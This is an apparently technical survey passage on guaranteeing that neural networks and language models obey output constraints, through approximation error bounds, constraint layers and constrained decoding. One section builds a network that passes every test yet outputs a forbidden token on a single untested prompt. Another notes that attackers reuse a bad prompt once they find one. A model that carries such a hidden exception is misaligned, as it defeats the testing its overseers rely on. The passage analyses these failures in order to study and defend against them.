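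The margin condition needs a bound on the error at every input, but training data give the error only at the training points. Alsmeier and colleagues use bounds on the slopes of the controller and the network to cover the other inputs. If these slopes add up to at most $L$, and the error at the training points is at most $\varepsilon_D$, then the error at an input a distance $\rho$ from a training point is at most $L\rho + \varepsilon_D$, provided the controller varies smoothly between the two points. With $L = 8$ and $\varepsilon_D = 0.02$, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires a training point within 0.01 of every input. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, a cube with sides of length 1 needs about 6 million training points in four dimensions, the number of dimensions in their simulated chemical reactor. In the 512 dimensions of a single token vector, the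 number of points needed is 870 digits long.

### Outputs chosen by the largest score

A language model that always picks the token with the largest score turns continuous numbers into a discrete choice, so a small error in the scores can have no effect at all. Suppose each score is off by at most $\varepsilon$. The leading score may fall by $\varepsilon$ while the runner-up rises by $\varepsilon$, so the choice is certain to stay the same if the lead exceeds $2\varepsilon$. With scores of 3.0 and 2.7, errors of 0.1 leave the order intact, but errors of 0.2 can reverse it. A rule that forbids certain tokens needs only the best permitted token to lead the best forbidden one by more than $2\varepsilon$. (If the program samples tokens instead, forbidden ones keep some probability whatever the lead.)

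This condition cannot hold throughout a connected region of input vectors if different tokens have the highest score in different parts of it. The scores vary continuously, so there must be a tie for the highest score somewhere between those parts. Prompts are isolated points in the region, so the ties can all fall between them, and the condition can hold at every prompt of a given length. But an approximation theorem does not guarantee that the top token's lead over the next is large at those prompts.

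In practice, many leads are very small. When a server processes several prompts together, it adds numbers in a different order, and rounding shifts the scores slightly. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small language model in a 16-bit format on the same sequences alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, all of them among the 4.3% of steps where the lead was below 0.05. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two 16-bit formats and likewise found that whether the token changed depended mainly on the size of the lead relative to the disturbance. The error accumulated over 22 layers did not distinguish the steps where the token changed from the others.

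A rate of 62 in 32,640 is about 0.19% per token. If changes were independent, 85% of 1,000-token responses would contain at least one, after which the model continues from a different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, for a seven-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of responses diverged between computing set-ups in the 16-bit format BF16, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format. A different response need not break any rule, but two networks whose scores agree to within a rounding error can still write different texts, so close scores do not guarantee that the texts have the same properties.

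Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried to widen the leads by training with a penalty for any lead below twice the measured disturbance. Token changes fell by 35%, and the share of responses that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The median lead at the remaining changes was still 0.125. Training made narrow leads rarer but did not eliminate them, as one would expect when it can trade the penalty off against other goals.

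### Average error permits exceptions

A margin does not help if the theorem bounds only the average error. Take inputs from a domain of volume 1, a target of 0 everywhere, and again let $K$ be the numbers of size at most 0.1. The target is as far inside $K$ as possible. Now let the network output 0 except for a spike of height 1 on a region of volume $10^{-4}$, with sides so steep that their volume is negligible. Its $L^2$ error is

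$$\left(1^2 \times 10^{-4}\right)^{1/2} = 0.01,$$

but every output on the spike is ten times the permitted size. A spike of height 100 on a region of volume $10^{-8}$ has the same $L^2$ error, so a small average error does not limit the size of a violation either.

Spikes of this kind are easy to build. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, use them as components of a feed-forward ReLU network. For an interval $[a,b]$ and a steepness $s$, the spike is

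$$\phi(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\min\{1,\; s(x-a)+1,\; s(b-x)+1\}\bigr).$$

The spike equals 1 on the interval and falls to exactly 0 within a distance of $1/s$ on either side. With more input coordinates, the minimum that defines the spike includes two terms for each coordinate. Adding a narrow enough spike to a network changes its $L^p$ error by an arbitrarily small amount, so for any error tolerance, however small, some networks that meet it break the rule.

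Training also produces networks that are accurate on average but inaccurate in places. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, fitted a feed-forward network to 1,000 samples of a wavy function on $[0,1]$. The $L^1$ error was 0.0028, but the largest (uniform) error was 0.19, almost 70 times as much. The network would therefore have broken a rule requiring its output to stay within 0.1 of the target. They also proved that guaranteeing a small uniform error for every target in a class of ReLU networks can require exponentially many samples in the input dimension, while polynomially many are enough for a small $L^2$ error.

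Yun and colleagues' construction without positional encodings has such exceptions. It outputs zero wherever two tokens share a grid cell, which breaks any rule that requires a nonzero output there.

### How much the average error does imply

A small average error does limit the volume of bad inputs. Suppose the target has a margin $t$, so that the output can leave $K$ only where the error exceeds $t$, and let $B$ be the set of inputs where that happens. If the $L^p$ error is at most $\varepsilon$, then

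$$\varepsilon^p \;\geq\; \int_B \|f(x)-g(x)\|_p^p\,dx \;\geq\; t^p\,\mathrm{vol}(B), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{vol}(B) \leq \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{t}\right)^p.$$

This is Markov's inequality. In the example, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $t = 0.1$ and $p = 2$, so the bound is 0.01, a hundred times the spike's actual volume. The $L^2$ error alone gives no better bound, because a spike barely higher than 0.1 on a volume of just under 0.01 would have the same error.

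A bound on volume is of little use for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 entries allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts, but each is a single point in the space of input vectors, and finitely many points have no volume. A network could therefore break the rule on every prompt and still meet any $L^p$ tolerance, as long as its errors are confined to a narrow enough spike around each one.

The inequality is more informative if the average runs over actual prompts, weighted by how often users enter them, because it then limits the share of prompts that lead to a violation. Even a small share matters when there are many users. If a fraction $q$ of prompts lead to a violation, the chance that $n$ random prompts include at least one of them is $1-(1-q)^n$. For $q = 10^{-4}$, this is about 10% for a test of 1,000 prompts, 63% for 10,000, and nearly 100% for a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language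 Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this formula to the chance of encountering a prompt whose risk exceeds a threshold.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, and they tried to forecast the failures that such tests miss. For each test query, they measured the probability $p$ that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be positive even if no sampled response shows the behaviour. They converted $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rank as a share of all queries. They then extended the line to estimate the risk of the worst query in a much larger set. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the estimate was within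 a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases.

These forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. But attackers do not draw prompts at random. Once they find one bad prompt, they can enter it every time, so its share among ordinary prompts no longer matters. A bound on the average error therefore covers a pattern of use but not an adversary. For this reason, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) recommends that a policy which no filter can enforce exactly should state a tolerated error rate, along with the pattern of use and the adversary for which it holds.

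### Inputs outside the domain

Approximation theorems on a compact domain do not constrain the network outside that domain. For example, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ matches the target 0 exactly on $[0,1]$, but outside this interval it outputs 0.2 at $x = 1.2$ and 99 at $x = 100$. Improving accuracy on $[0,1]$ would not reveal or prevent these outputs.

The vectors for a finite vocabulary all lie in a bounded region, so the domain can be chosen to include all ordinary prompts of the right length. But most of the theorems fix the length, so a longer prompt is outside the domain even if it contains only familiar words. Someone with direct access to the network could also enter vectors that correspond to no token and lie outside the domain.

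### Networks that pass every test and break the rule

Universal approximation theorems do not involve the set $K$. They guarantee that some transformer is close to a given function, whether that function obeys the rule or breaks it. They therefore give no reason to expect a network to obey the rule, even if a developer has tested it on many inputs.

Suppose a function $f$ gives a well-behaved model's next-token scores on prompts of a fixed length. Let $x^*$ be an untested prompt, and let $\phi$ be a spike that equals 1 at $x^*$ and 0 at every tested prompt. Define $f'$ by adding $M\phi$ to the score of a forbidden token, with $M$ large enough to give that token the highest score at $x^*$ by a wide margin. If $f$ is a Hölder function, so is $f'$, and by the theorem of Jiao and colleagues there are transformers $g$ and $g'$ that approximate $f$ and $f'$ with uniform error at most $\varepsilon$.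 If the top token under $f$ leads by more than $2\varepsilon$ on every tested prompt, $g$ and $g'$ have the same top token on all of those prompts. But at $x^*$, the forbidden token has the highest score only under $g'$.

After a million tests, nearly all of the $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts could still be $x^*$. Similarly, Alsmeier and colleagues note that for any finite training set there is a network that fits it to any chosen accuracy, but that its accuracy on those points implies nothing about other inputs. They get their guarantee by combining the data with bounds on the slopes. Such a bound would exclude $g'$ if it were too strict to let the spike rise and fall between neighbouring prompts.

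The theorem does not count networks or describe which one training produces, so its neutrality between $g$ and $g'$ does not mean that training is equally likely to produce either. Training is biased toward some functions, but the bias toward low average sensitivity that Hahn and Rofin studied offers little protection against an isolated exception. In a yes-or-no function on $n$ bits, changing the answer for a single string changes the average sensitivity by at most $2n/2^n$, which for 30 bits is less than one ten-millionth.

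### What expressivity rules out

A defender of the original argument can reply that training cannot make a network do something that no setting of its weights achieves. For example, if a transformer uses position only in its softmax attention scores, no amount of training will make it mark the first token of an input that repeats one token. Kratsios and colleagues accordingly say that a class of models must have the universal approximation property to give optimal results, in the limit, for every continuous loss function.

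A universality theorem can also help diagnose failures. Baader and colleagues proved that for every continuous function on a compact domain, some ReLU network approximates it and has output ranges that a simple method can bound almost exactly. They infer that if developers fail to find such a network, either the networks they tried were too small or the optimiser failed. The same inference holds for transformers, for any rule that the target function satisfies with a margin, if the theorem bounds the uniform error. The cause of a failure is then the network's size, the data or the training, not the type of architecture.

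This is a benefit, but satisfying a rule does not require universality. A network that always outputs 0 stays within 0.1 of zero, whatever its task. A developer needs a network that both satisfies the rule and performs its task, and a family can contain one without being able to approximate every continuous function. Universality also allows networks of any size. If a model with six blocks keeps violating a rule, the theorem implies that some larger transformer may do better, but it does not guarantee that six blocks are enough.

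## Networks whose outputs always lie in a given set

If a network's last layer cannot produce anything outside the permitted set $K$, the network satisfies the rule exactly. For example, a layer that clips every number to the range from −0.1 to 0.1 turns the forbidden output 0.1001 into 0.1, whatever the weights of the earlier layers. The network must also still be able to approximate every continuous function that obeys the rule. Kratsios and colleagues proved that a network can meet both requirements for every compact $K$, provided that it may draw its output at random.

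### Averages of permitted points

Their construction uses a simplified form of attention. There are no queries or keys. Instead, a feed-forward network $\hat f$ turns the input $x$ into $N$ scores, and the values are points $Y_1, \ldots, Y_N$ of $K$ that do not depend on the input. The output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}(\hat f(x))_i \, Y_i.$$

This layer appears once, at the end. No blocks pass information between tokens, so the model is closer to a feed-forward network with an attention-like output layer than to a language model.

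If $K$ is convex, it contains every weighted average of its points, so the output lies in $K$ for every $x$ and every choice of $\hat f$. The guarantee therefore holds whether or not the network has been trained well, even on inputs unlike any in the training data. The softmax layer of a language model is a special case where the $Y_i$ are the vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

Weighted averages of finitely many points may not cover all of $K$. If $K$ is a disc of radius 1, the averages of $N$ evenly spaced points on its edge fill only a polygon, which falls short of the edge by up to $1 - \cos(\pi/N)$. This maximum gap is 0.049 for ten points and 0.0005 for a hundred.

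### Sampling when K is not convex

Averaging fails if $K$ is a circle without its interior. The points $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ both lie on the circle, but their average is the centre, which does not. Kratsios and colleagues instead draw one of the $Y_i$ at random, using the softmax weights as probabilities. Every draw lies in $K$ because every $Y_i$ does, and the mean of the draws is the weighted average above. Language models do the same when they sample a token, so they output a word such as "cat" or "dog" rather than an average of the two.

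Sampling also avoids a topological obstacle. Let $K$ consist of the two numbers 0 and 1, and let the inputs fill the interval $[0,1]$. A continuous function that equals 0 at one input and 1 at another must equal 1/2 somewhere between them, and 1/2 is not in $K$. So a continuous, deterministic network whose outputs always lie in $K$ must give the same output for every input. The same holds for any connected domain.

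If the network samples its output, the probability of drawing 1 can rise smoothly from almost 0 to almost 1, while each draw is still either 0 or 1. For inputs near the switch, however, 0 and 1 are about equally likely. Choosing the most probable point instead would make the output deterministic and keep it in $K$, but it would jump between 0 and 1 at the switch.

### Which guarantees hold for which inputs

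The main theorem takes a nonempty compact set $K$, a continuous loss $L(x,y)$ that measures how bad the output $y$ is for the input $x$, and a probability distribution over inputs. If the aim is to approximate a function $f$ with values in $K$, the loss is the distance $\|f(x) - y\|$ and the best output is $f(x)$. For every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, there are finitely many points $Y_i$ in $K$ and a feed-forward network $\hat f$ with the following properties:

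- For every input $x$, every possible draw lies in $K$.
- With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over the inputs, the expected distance from the draw to a best output in $K$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

(The theorem also allows a second, input-dependent set of rules, which the outputs satisfy only approximately.)

The outputs on the exceptional inputs in the second statement may thus be poor, but they still lie in the given set. On the other inputs, a draw can still be far from the best output, because the theorem bounds only the expected distance. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the distance exceeds $t$ is at most $\varepsilon/t$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $t = 0.1$, this allows up to one draw in ten to be more than 0.1 from the best output.

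For smooth targets, a second theorem removes the exceptional inputs and bounds the expected distance at every $x$ in the cube $[0,1]^n$. If $K$ is also convex, replacing the draw with the weighted average gives a deterministic network with small uniform error whose outputs all lie in $K$.

The construction behind the second theorem has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder approximates $f$ in the ordinary way, so its output may lie slightly outside $K$. The decoder turns that output into a distribution over nearby points of $K$. The decoder has to be random because a non-convex set can have several points that are equally closest to the encoder's output.

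The number of points can be very large. If the network draws its output from the points $Y_i$, at least one of them must lie within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$ for each $x$ the bound covers. A target that takes every value on a circle of radius 1 therefore needs about $\pi/\varepsilon$ points, or 314 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. For outputs with $m$ coordinates, Kratsios and colleagues give an explicit bound on the number of points of order $\varepsilon^{-m/s}$, where $s$ is roughly $\log m/\log d$ if $K$ lies in a smooth surface of dimension $d$. With $m = 100$ and $d = 10$, the exponent is 50, so a tolerance of 0.1 gives $10^{50}$ points, ignoring constants, compared with $10^{100}$ without the lower-dimensional surface.

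### The sphere experiment

Kratsios and colleagues tested the idea on the unit sphere in three dimensions. In each of 500 runs, they generated a random function from 1,000 input numbers to the sphere. A random matrix reduced the input to two numbers, a random quadratic transformed each one, and the results served as angles. They trained three networks on 1,000 examples and tested them on 100 more. The $Y_i$ were outputs from the training data. To get a single answer from the probabilistic network, they used the Fréchet mean, which is the point on the sphere with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the $Y_i$, measured along the surface.

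| Network | Mean distance from the sphere | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.274 | 0.384 |
| Attention with ordinary averages | 0.822 | 0.334 |
| Probabilistic attention | 0.000 | 0.657 |

The ordinary averages mostly fell inside the hollow sphere, while the probabilistic network stayed on the surface. But its error was almost twice as large, and none of the errors was low. A network that always outputs the centre has a squared error of 1, or 0.333 per coordinate. A point on the sphere chosen independently of the target has an expected squared error of 0.667 per coordinate if the targets are spread evenly. If the reported errors are averages over the three coordinates, as is usual, the probabilistic network did hardly better than guessing. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the outputs stay in the set, but provides little evidence about accuracy.

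An easier test gives a better idea of how much accuracy is lost by keeping the outputs in the set. Here $K$ was a convex set in the plane, and only the final layer was trained. A plain network had a mean squared error of 0.0004, and its outputs lay on average 0.005 outside $K$. The attention network with ordinary averages had an error of 0.004, and its outputs never left $K$.

### Projection onto a convex set

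For a closed convex $K$ there is a simpler route: take any network and move its output to the nearest point of $K$. Let $y$ be the network's output, $p$ the point of $K$ nearest to $y$, and $z$ the target value, which lies in $K$. The segment from $p$ to $z$ lies in $K$ and contains no point closer to $y$ than $p$, so $(y-p)\cdot(z-p) \leq 0$. Therefore

$$\|y-z\|^2 = \|y-p\|^2 + \|p-z\|^2 - 2\,(y-p)\cdot(z-p) \;\geq\; \|p-z\|^2.$$

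Projection thus never increases the distance to a target in $K$. If a network is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ at every input, the projected network is too, and all its outputs lie in $K$. The argument treats each input separately, so it also works for average error and for sets $K(x)$ that change with the input. The approximation theorems for transformers therefore extend to transformers that satisfy a convex constraint exactly. Min and Azizan prove a version for feed-forward ReLU networks and average error.

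The proof fails for a circle because the centre is equally far from all its points. Even for convex sets, finding the nearest point usually means solving an optimisation problem for each input, both in training and in use. Several recent designs avoid this optimisation.

### Layers for linear rules

HardNet, the main method of Min and Azizan, enforces rules of the form $b^l(x) \leq A(x)\,y \leq b^u(x)$, where each row of the matrix $A(x)$ expresses one rule. Leaving out the dependence on $x$, it replaces the network's output $y$ with

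$$y + A^{+}\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(b^l - Ay) - \mathrm{ReLU}(Ay - b^u)\right], \qquad A^{+} = A^T(AA^T)^{-1}.$$

Each ReLU gives the size of a violation, or zero if there is none. Multiplying by $A^{+}$ turns the violations into a shift of $y$ that brings every broken rule exactly to its limit and leaves the entries of $Ay$ for the other rules unchanged. In the earlier example, the first output must be at least $x$ times the second. At $x = 1$, the pair $(3,5)$ breaks this rule by 2, and HardNet moves it to $(4,4)$.

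The formula assumes that some output satisfies all the rules and that the rows of $A(x)$ are linearly independent, so there can be no more rows than output coordinates. With several rules, the new point need not be the nearest one in $K$, and its distance to the target can grow by a factor of up to $1 + 2\|A^{+}\|\|A\|$. If $A(x)$ is continuous on a compact domain, this factor is bounded and the networks are still universal approximators, but the factor can be large if two rules are nearly parallel.

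Min and Azizan tested HardNet on a function over $[-2,2]$, with different output regions forbidden in different parts of the interval. The 50 training examples came only from $[-1.2,1.2]$. HardNet never violated the constraints and had a mean squared error of 0.16. A plain network had an error of 1.85 and a largest violation of 3.16. Adding a penalty for violations during training raised these to 2.36 and 3.70. Unlike the penalty, which applies only to training inputs, HardNet's layer applies to every input.

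HardNet cannot keep a pair of numbers inside a triangle, because a triangle has three sides and there are only two outputs. CAffNet, by Zhao and colleagues, allows any number of linear rules. If the network's output breaks a rule, CAffNet computes, for each group of rules, a point where those rules hold with equality. A second trained network adjusts this point in any direction that the group leaves free. CAffNet then discards the candidates that break some other rule and outputs the nearest of the rest. For a triangle, the candidates include the three corners, so at least one always remains.

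The drawback is that the number of groups can reach $2^m - 1$ for $m$ rules, or about a million for 20. Zhao and colleagues compared methods on an optimisation problem with five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities. CAffNet satisfied all the constraints. HardNet, which they used outside its assumptions, violated nearly every equality, by 0.008 on average. For 1,000 test problems, CAffNet took 1.3 seconds, HardNet 0.002 seconds and a conventional solver 26 seconds.

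A transformer version of CAffNet also satisfied every constraint in this test, but its solutions were poor. Its average objective was −0.158 (lower is better), compared with −0.343 for the feed-forward version and −0.349 for the solver.

### Mixing in a safe answer

Another way to keep outputs in $K(x)$ is to prepare an answer that is always permitted and move towards it when necessary. Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, combine a "task network", trained for accuracy, with a "safe network" that obeys the rules for all inputs in a known range. The output is

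$$(1-\alpha)\, y_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, y_{\text{safe}},$$

with the smallest $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that satisfies every rule. If the limit is 10, the task network outputs 12 and the safe network outputs 6, then $\alpha = 1/3$ and the result is exactly 10.

In practice the safe network is a linear function of the input. Constante Flores and colleagues find it before training by solving an optimisation problem (a linear or semidefinite program) that maximises its margin inside the limits. The margin matters because a safe answer exactly on a limit would force $\alpha = 1$ whenever the task network exceeded that limit, even slightly. The method requires linear rules, a compact set that contains all future inputs, and a linear function that is safe on that whole set.

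They used it to set the output of generators in a power grid with 200 connection points, a problem with 1,527 output variables and 1,044 inequalities. The network violated no constraints, and its solutions were on average 0.99% worse than the optimum, compared with 11.54% for the safe network alone. It took 2.5 milliseconds per problem, while an exact solver took 5.5. On a grid with 14 connection points, the network took 2.1 milliseconds and the exact solver 0.6, so the network saves time only on larger problems.

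Projection can also hinder training. If the limit is 1, clipping sends both 3 and 5 to 1, so a small change in the raw output has no effect and the gradient is zero. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, avoid this with a layer that sends different raw outputs to different points inside $K$. It needs a convex $K$ with an interior and a known interior point, the anchor $u_0$. For a raw output $u$, let $q(u)$ be $u$ itself if it lies in $K$, and otherwise the point where the line from $u_0$ to $u$ leaves $K$. The layer returns

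$$u_0 + r\!\left(\|u-u_0\|^2\right)\left(q(u)-u_0\right),$$

where $r$ increases with the distance from the anchor but stays below 1. Take $K = [-1,1]$, $u_0 = 0$ and $r(\rho) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\rho/(\rho+1)$. Then 3 becomes 0.95 and 5 becomes 0.98.

The network can approach the boundary of $K$ but never reach it, which is a drawback when the best answer lies on the boundary, as it often does in optimisation. The layer also changes outputs that were already permitted (0.5 becomes 0.3), so a developer has to train the network with the layer in place. If $K$ depends on the input, each input may need a new anchor.

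In a test on investment portfolios of 11 assets, with at most 25% in any one, this layer achieved a Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) of 0.70, compared with 0.44 for nearest-point projection. It was also faster, taking 0.76 milliseconds per evaluation instead of 5.81. In a second test, on sending cars to city districts, it did no better than three of the four other constraint layers, so the gain depends on the task.

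### Sets that a program can compute with

All these methods need $K$ in an explicit form, which the approximation theorems do not supply. Kratsios and colleagues' method needs points of $K$, HardNet and CAffNet need the matrix $A(x)$ and the limits, and Schneider and Kuhn's method needs an interior point and a way to find the boundary. The decision-rule method needs the rules for all possible inputs in advance.

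Probability vectors pose no difficulty, because linear conditions describe them completely and a softmax layer enforces them.

A limit on a robot's force is nearly as easy to enforce. If the total force may not exceed 50 newtons, $K$ is a ball, and the layer can shrink any larger force to 50 newtons without changing its direction. A collision rule is harder to enforce because it concerns where the robot will be, while the network outputs only the next command. Engineers convert this rule into a limit on the command using a barrier function $h$, which is positive in safe positions and must not fall too fast. For a robot approaching a wall, $h$ can be the distance to the wall, and the rule can be that the speed towards the wall, in metres per second, is at most half that distance in metres. The limit is then 1 metre per second at 2 metres and 0.1 at 20 centimetres. This constraint is linear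 in the speed and depends on the input, so HardNet or CAffNet can enforce it.

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, did this for a simulated robot with speed limits and three obstacles. They used a version of CAffNet that needs less computation and checks only single rules and groups of the largest size. The resulting controller broke no rule and stayed closer to the original controller's commands than a conventional safety filter did (a score of 226, against 379 for the filter's better setting, where lower is better). The result assumes that someone has supplied a valid barrier function. An obstacle missing from the robot's map does not appear in $K(x)$, and Zhao and colleagues warn in the CAffNet paper that the guarantee covers only the constraints the designer specified. The physical model can also be wrong. Bae, Roh and Choi (2025),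 in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, use a variant of HardNet to enforce a stability condition on a model learned from data. They need further assumptions to extend the condition to the real system.

The set of harmless texts has no such description. Texts are discrete and cannot be averaged, so the convex methods do not apply. A help desk that chooses from a list of 10,000 approved replies satisfies its rule exactly, but harmless texts in general are far too numerous to list, since a vocabulary of 50,000 entries allows about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. There is also no formula that tests whether a text is harmless, because the same instructions can be harmless in reply to one person and dangerous in reply to another.

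A developer can replace the set of harmless texts with a set that a program can test, such as all texts that a trained classifier scores as safe. A system that releases only texts from this set still releases any harmful text that the classifier misses. Formal rules such as the grammar of JSON are easier to enforce, because a program can check them as the model writes and mask any token that would break them.

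## Enforcing a rule on generated text

Most rules apply to the finished text, but a language model generates it one token at a time. A program that runs alongside the model can still enforce many of these rules exactly by restricting which tokens can come next.

### Why sampling breaks an absolute ban

A softmax layer gives every token a positive probability, so every possible string also has a positive probability (Lin, Jaech et al., 2021, *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*). Training can therefore make a forbidden token very unlikely, but not impossible. If the token has a probability of one in a million at each step, independently, the earlier formula for rare bad prompts, $1-(1-q)^n$, gives a 63% chance that it appears at least once in a million tokens, or a thousand responses of a thousand tokens each. Lowering the probability to one in a billion reduces the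 chance over a million tokens to 0.1%, but over a billion tokens it is 63% again. Computers round extremely small probabilities to zero, but in 32-bit arithmetic this happens only when a token's score is more than about 100 below the highest. Always picking the most probable token avoids the problem only if a forbidden token never has the highest score.

### Masking forbidden tokens

The usual remedy is constrained decoding, or masking. It needs a program that reads the text so far and determines which tokens may follow. For simple rules this program can be a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung et al., 2024) gives the example of a text that must contain the phrase "gets cold". If each word is one token, three states are enough. The automaton starts in state A and moves to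 B when it reads "gets". From B, "cold" takes it to C, another "gets" leaves it in B, and anything else returns it to A. It never leaves C, and the text is valid if the automaton is in C at the end.

Each token then takes four steps:

1. The model computes its probabilities as usual.
2. The program looks up which tokens the automaton's current state allows.
3. It sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and divides the rest by their total.
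4. It draws a token and updates the state.

Suppose the automaton is in state A, and the model gives "gets" a probability of 0.1, "soon" 0.5 and the end-of-text marker 0.4. Ending the text here would break the rule, so the program removes the marker. It then divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.6, which raises "gets" to 0.17 and "soon" to 0.83.

JSON needs more than a finite automaton, because its brackets can nest to any depth. A parser for a context-free grammar handles this by keeping a list of open brackets. The parser is an ordinary program outside the network, so the circuit limits on transformers do not apply to it. It must also handle tokens that contain only part of a word. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a grammar with the operators bvand, bvlshr and bvor. The letters "bv" could begin any of the three, so a second component, the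 lexer, keeps track of the unfinished word.

For a set $L$ of valid texts, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) defines the allowed tokens after a text $x$ as

$$c(x) = \{v : xvy \in L \text{ for some } y\}.$$

A token $v$ is allowed if at least one continuation $y$, possibly empty, makes the whole text valid. If the mask follows this definition exactly, every finished text is valid, no matter how badly the model was trained. An unfinished text can also always be continued, because it has at least one allowed next token and softmax gives that token a positive probability.

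A checker that tests only whether the text has broken the rule so far gives a weaker guarantee. For example, a line of verse might need to have exactly twelve syllables and end with "silver". After eleven syllables, the line hasn't broken the rule, but "silver" no longer fits, so the program has to go back or give up.

Even an exact mask does not guarantee that the text ends. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, point out that a model can keep opening JSON brackets until it reaches its length limit. The mask allows each bracket because a longer text could close them all, but the truncated text is invalid. In their tests on function calls (structured requests to other software) with a 128-token limit, ordinary masking produced valid JSON about 95% of the time.

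They solve this by making the mask depend on the number of tokens left. The program works backward from the last position and records which states can still reach a valid ending in time. In the earlier example, state A needs at least two more tokens, so if exactly two are left, the mask allows only "gets" and then "cold". All outputs were valid with this mask. Generation took 10% longer than without a mask, compared with 8% longer for ordinary masking. The method requires a finite automaton, which Dang and colleagues built from the specification of each function.

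### How masking changes the probabilities

A text can satisfy the rule and still be poor. Zhang and colleagues required a sentence to end with "in the park". Under a plain mask, the model produced an unrelated fragment with the phrase tacked on at the end.

An example with two-token strings shows the cause. Suppose the rule allows only `aa` and `bb`. The model starts with `a` 90% of the time, but then writes a second `a` only 1% of the time. It starts with `b` 10% of the time, and then writes a second `b` 90% of the time. Without a mask, it produces `aa` with probability $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$ and `bb` with probability $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, so about 9% of its valid strings are `aa` and 91% are `bb`.

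Masking reverses this preference. Both first tokens are allowed, so the model still generates a first 90% of the time. The mask then forces the second token to be a as well, however low its probability under the model, so 90% of the outputs are aa.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, found the same effect in a real model. They prompted Mixtral, an open-weight language model, for a binary string ending in 1, and about 90% of its outputs ended in 1. They then added a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings that start with 1. Eight of the permitted strings end in 1, but the share of outputs ending in 1 fell to 30%, because whenever the model began with 0, the mask forced it to output 00000.

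One exact remedy is rejection sampling, which runs the model without a mask and discards invalid texts until a valid one appears. In the two-token example this takes about ten attempts on average, because only 9.9% of the model's strings are valid. The method is impractical for a rule that the model satisfies only once in a billion attempts.

There is also an exact rule for choosing the next token. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the model, continuing from $x$ without a mask, produces a valid text. Then, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives from Bayes' rule, the correct probability of the next token $v$ is

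$$p(v \mid x, \text{valid}) = p(v \mid x)\,\frac{h(xv)}{h(x)}.$$

In the example, $h$ is 0.01 after a and 0.9 after b. Multiplying the probabilities of a and b, 0.9 and 0.1, by these values and rescaling gives the correct 9% and 91%. Masking amounts to replacing $h$ with 1 wherever it is positive. Computing $h$ exactly requires summing over all possible continuations, so practical methods have to estimate it.

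### Estimating the chance of a valid ending

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, uses its own samples to update its estimates. It starts as ordinary masking, with an estimate of 1 for every allowed beginning. After each sample, it lowers the estimates for the beginnings of that text by the probability that the mask removed. If the first sample in the example is aa, the estimate after a falls from 1 to 0.01, and the next sample starts with a only 8% of the time. Once the method has also sampled bb, its probabilities are exact. In general, its probabilities converge to the correct ones as the number of samples grows.

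ASAp can converge slowly. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems. ASAp came closer than masking to the correct distribution on the two groups of programming problems, but not on a small group of parsing problems. On one programming problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct solutions and masking produced 12, but on another ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363. According to *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025), ASAp still distorts the distribution because it draws each sample through a mask. The method in that paper records dead ends in a similar way but rejects invalid samples, so its results are exact. In a small test by Özgü and colleagues, this method rejected between 44% and 62% of its attempts.

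Zhang and colleagues' system, Ctrl-G, estimates $h$ with a simpler model, a hidden Markov model trained on text generated by the language model. At each step, this model is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and that state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. A program can therefore work backward from the last position and compute the chance of a valid ending for every pair of hidden state and automaton state. For $n$ tokens, $k$ hidden states and an automaton with $m$ transitions, the work is proportional to $nmk^2$.

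The hidden Markov model is an approximation, but its errors can affect only which valid text is generated and cannot make the output invalid. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) proves this guarantee of validity for a related method. At the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the estimate is exactly 1 for a valid text and 0 for an invalid one.

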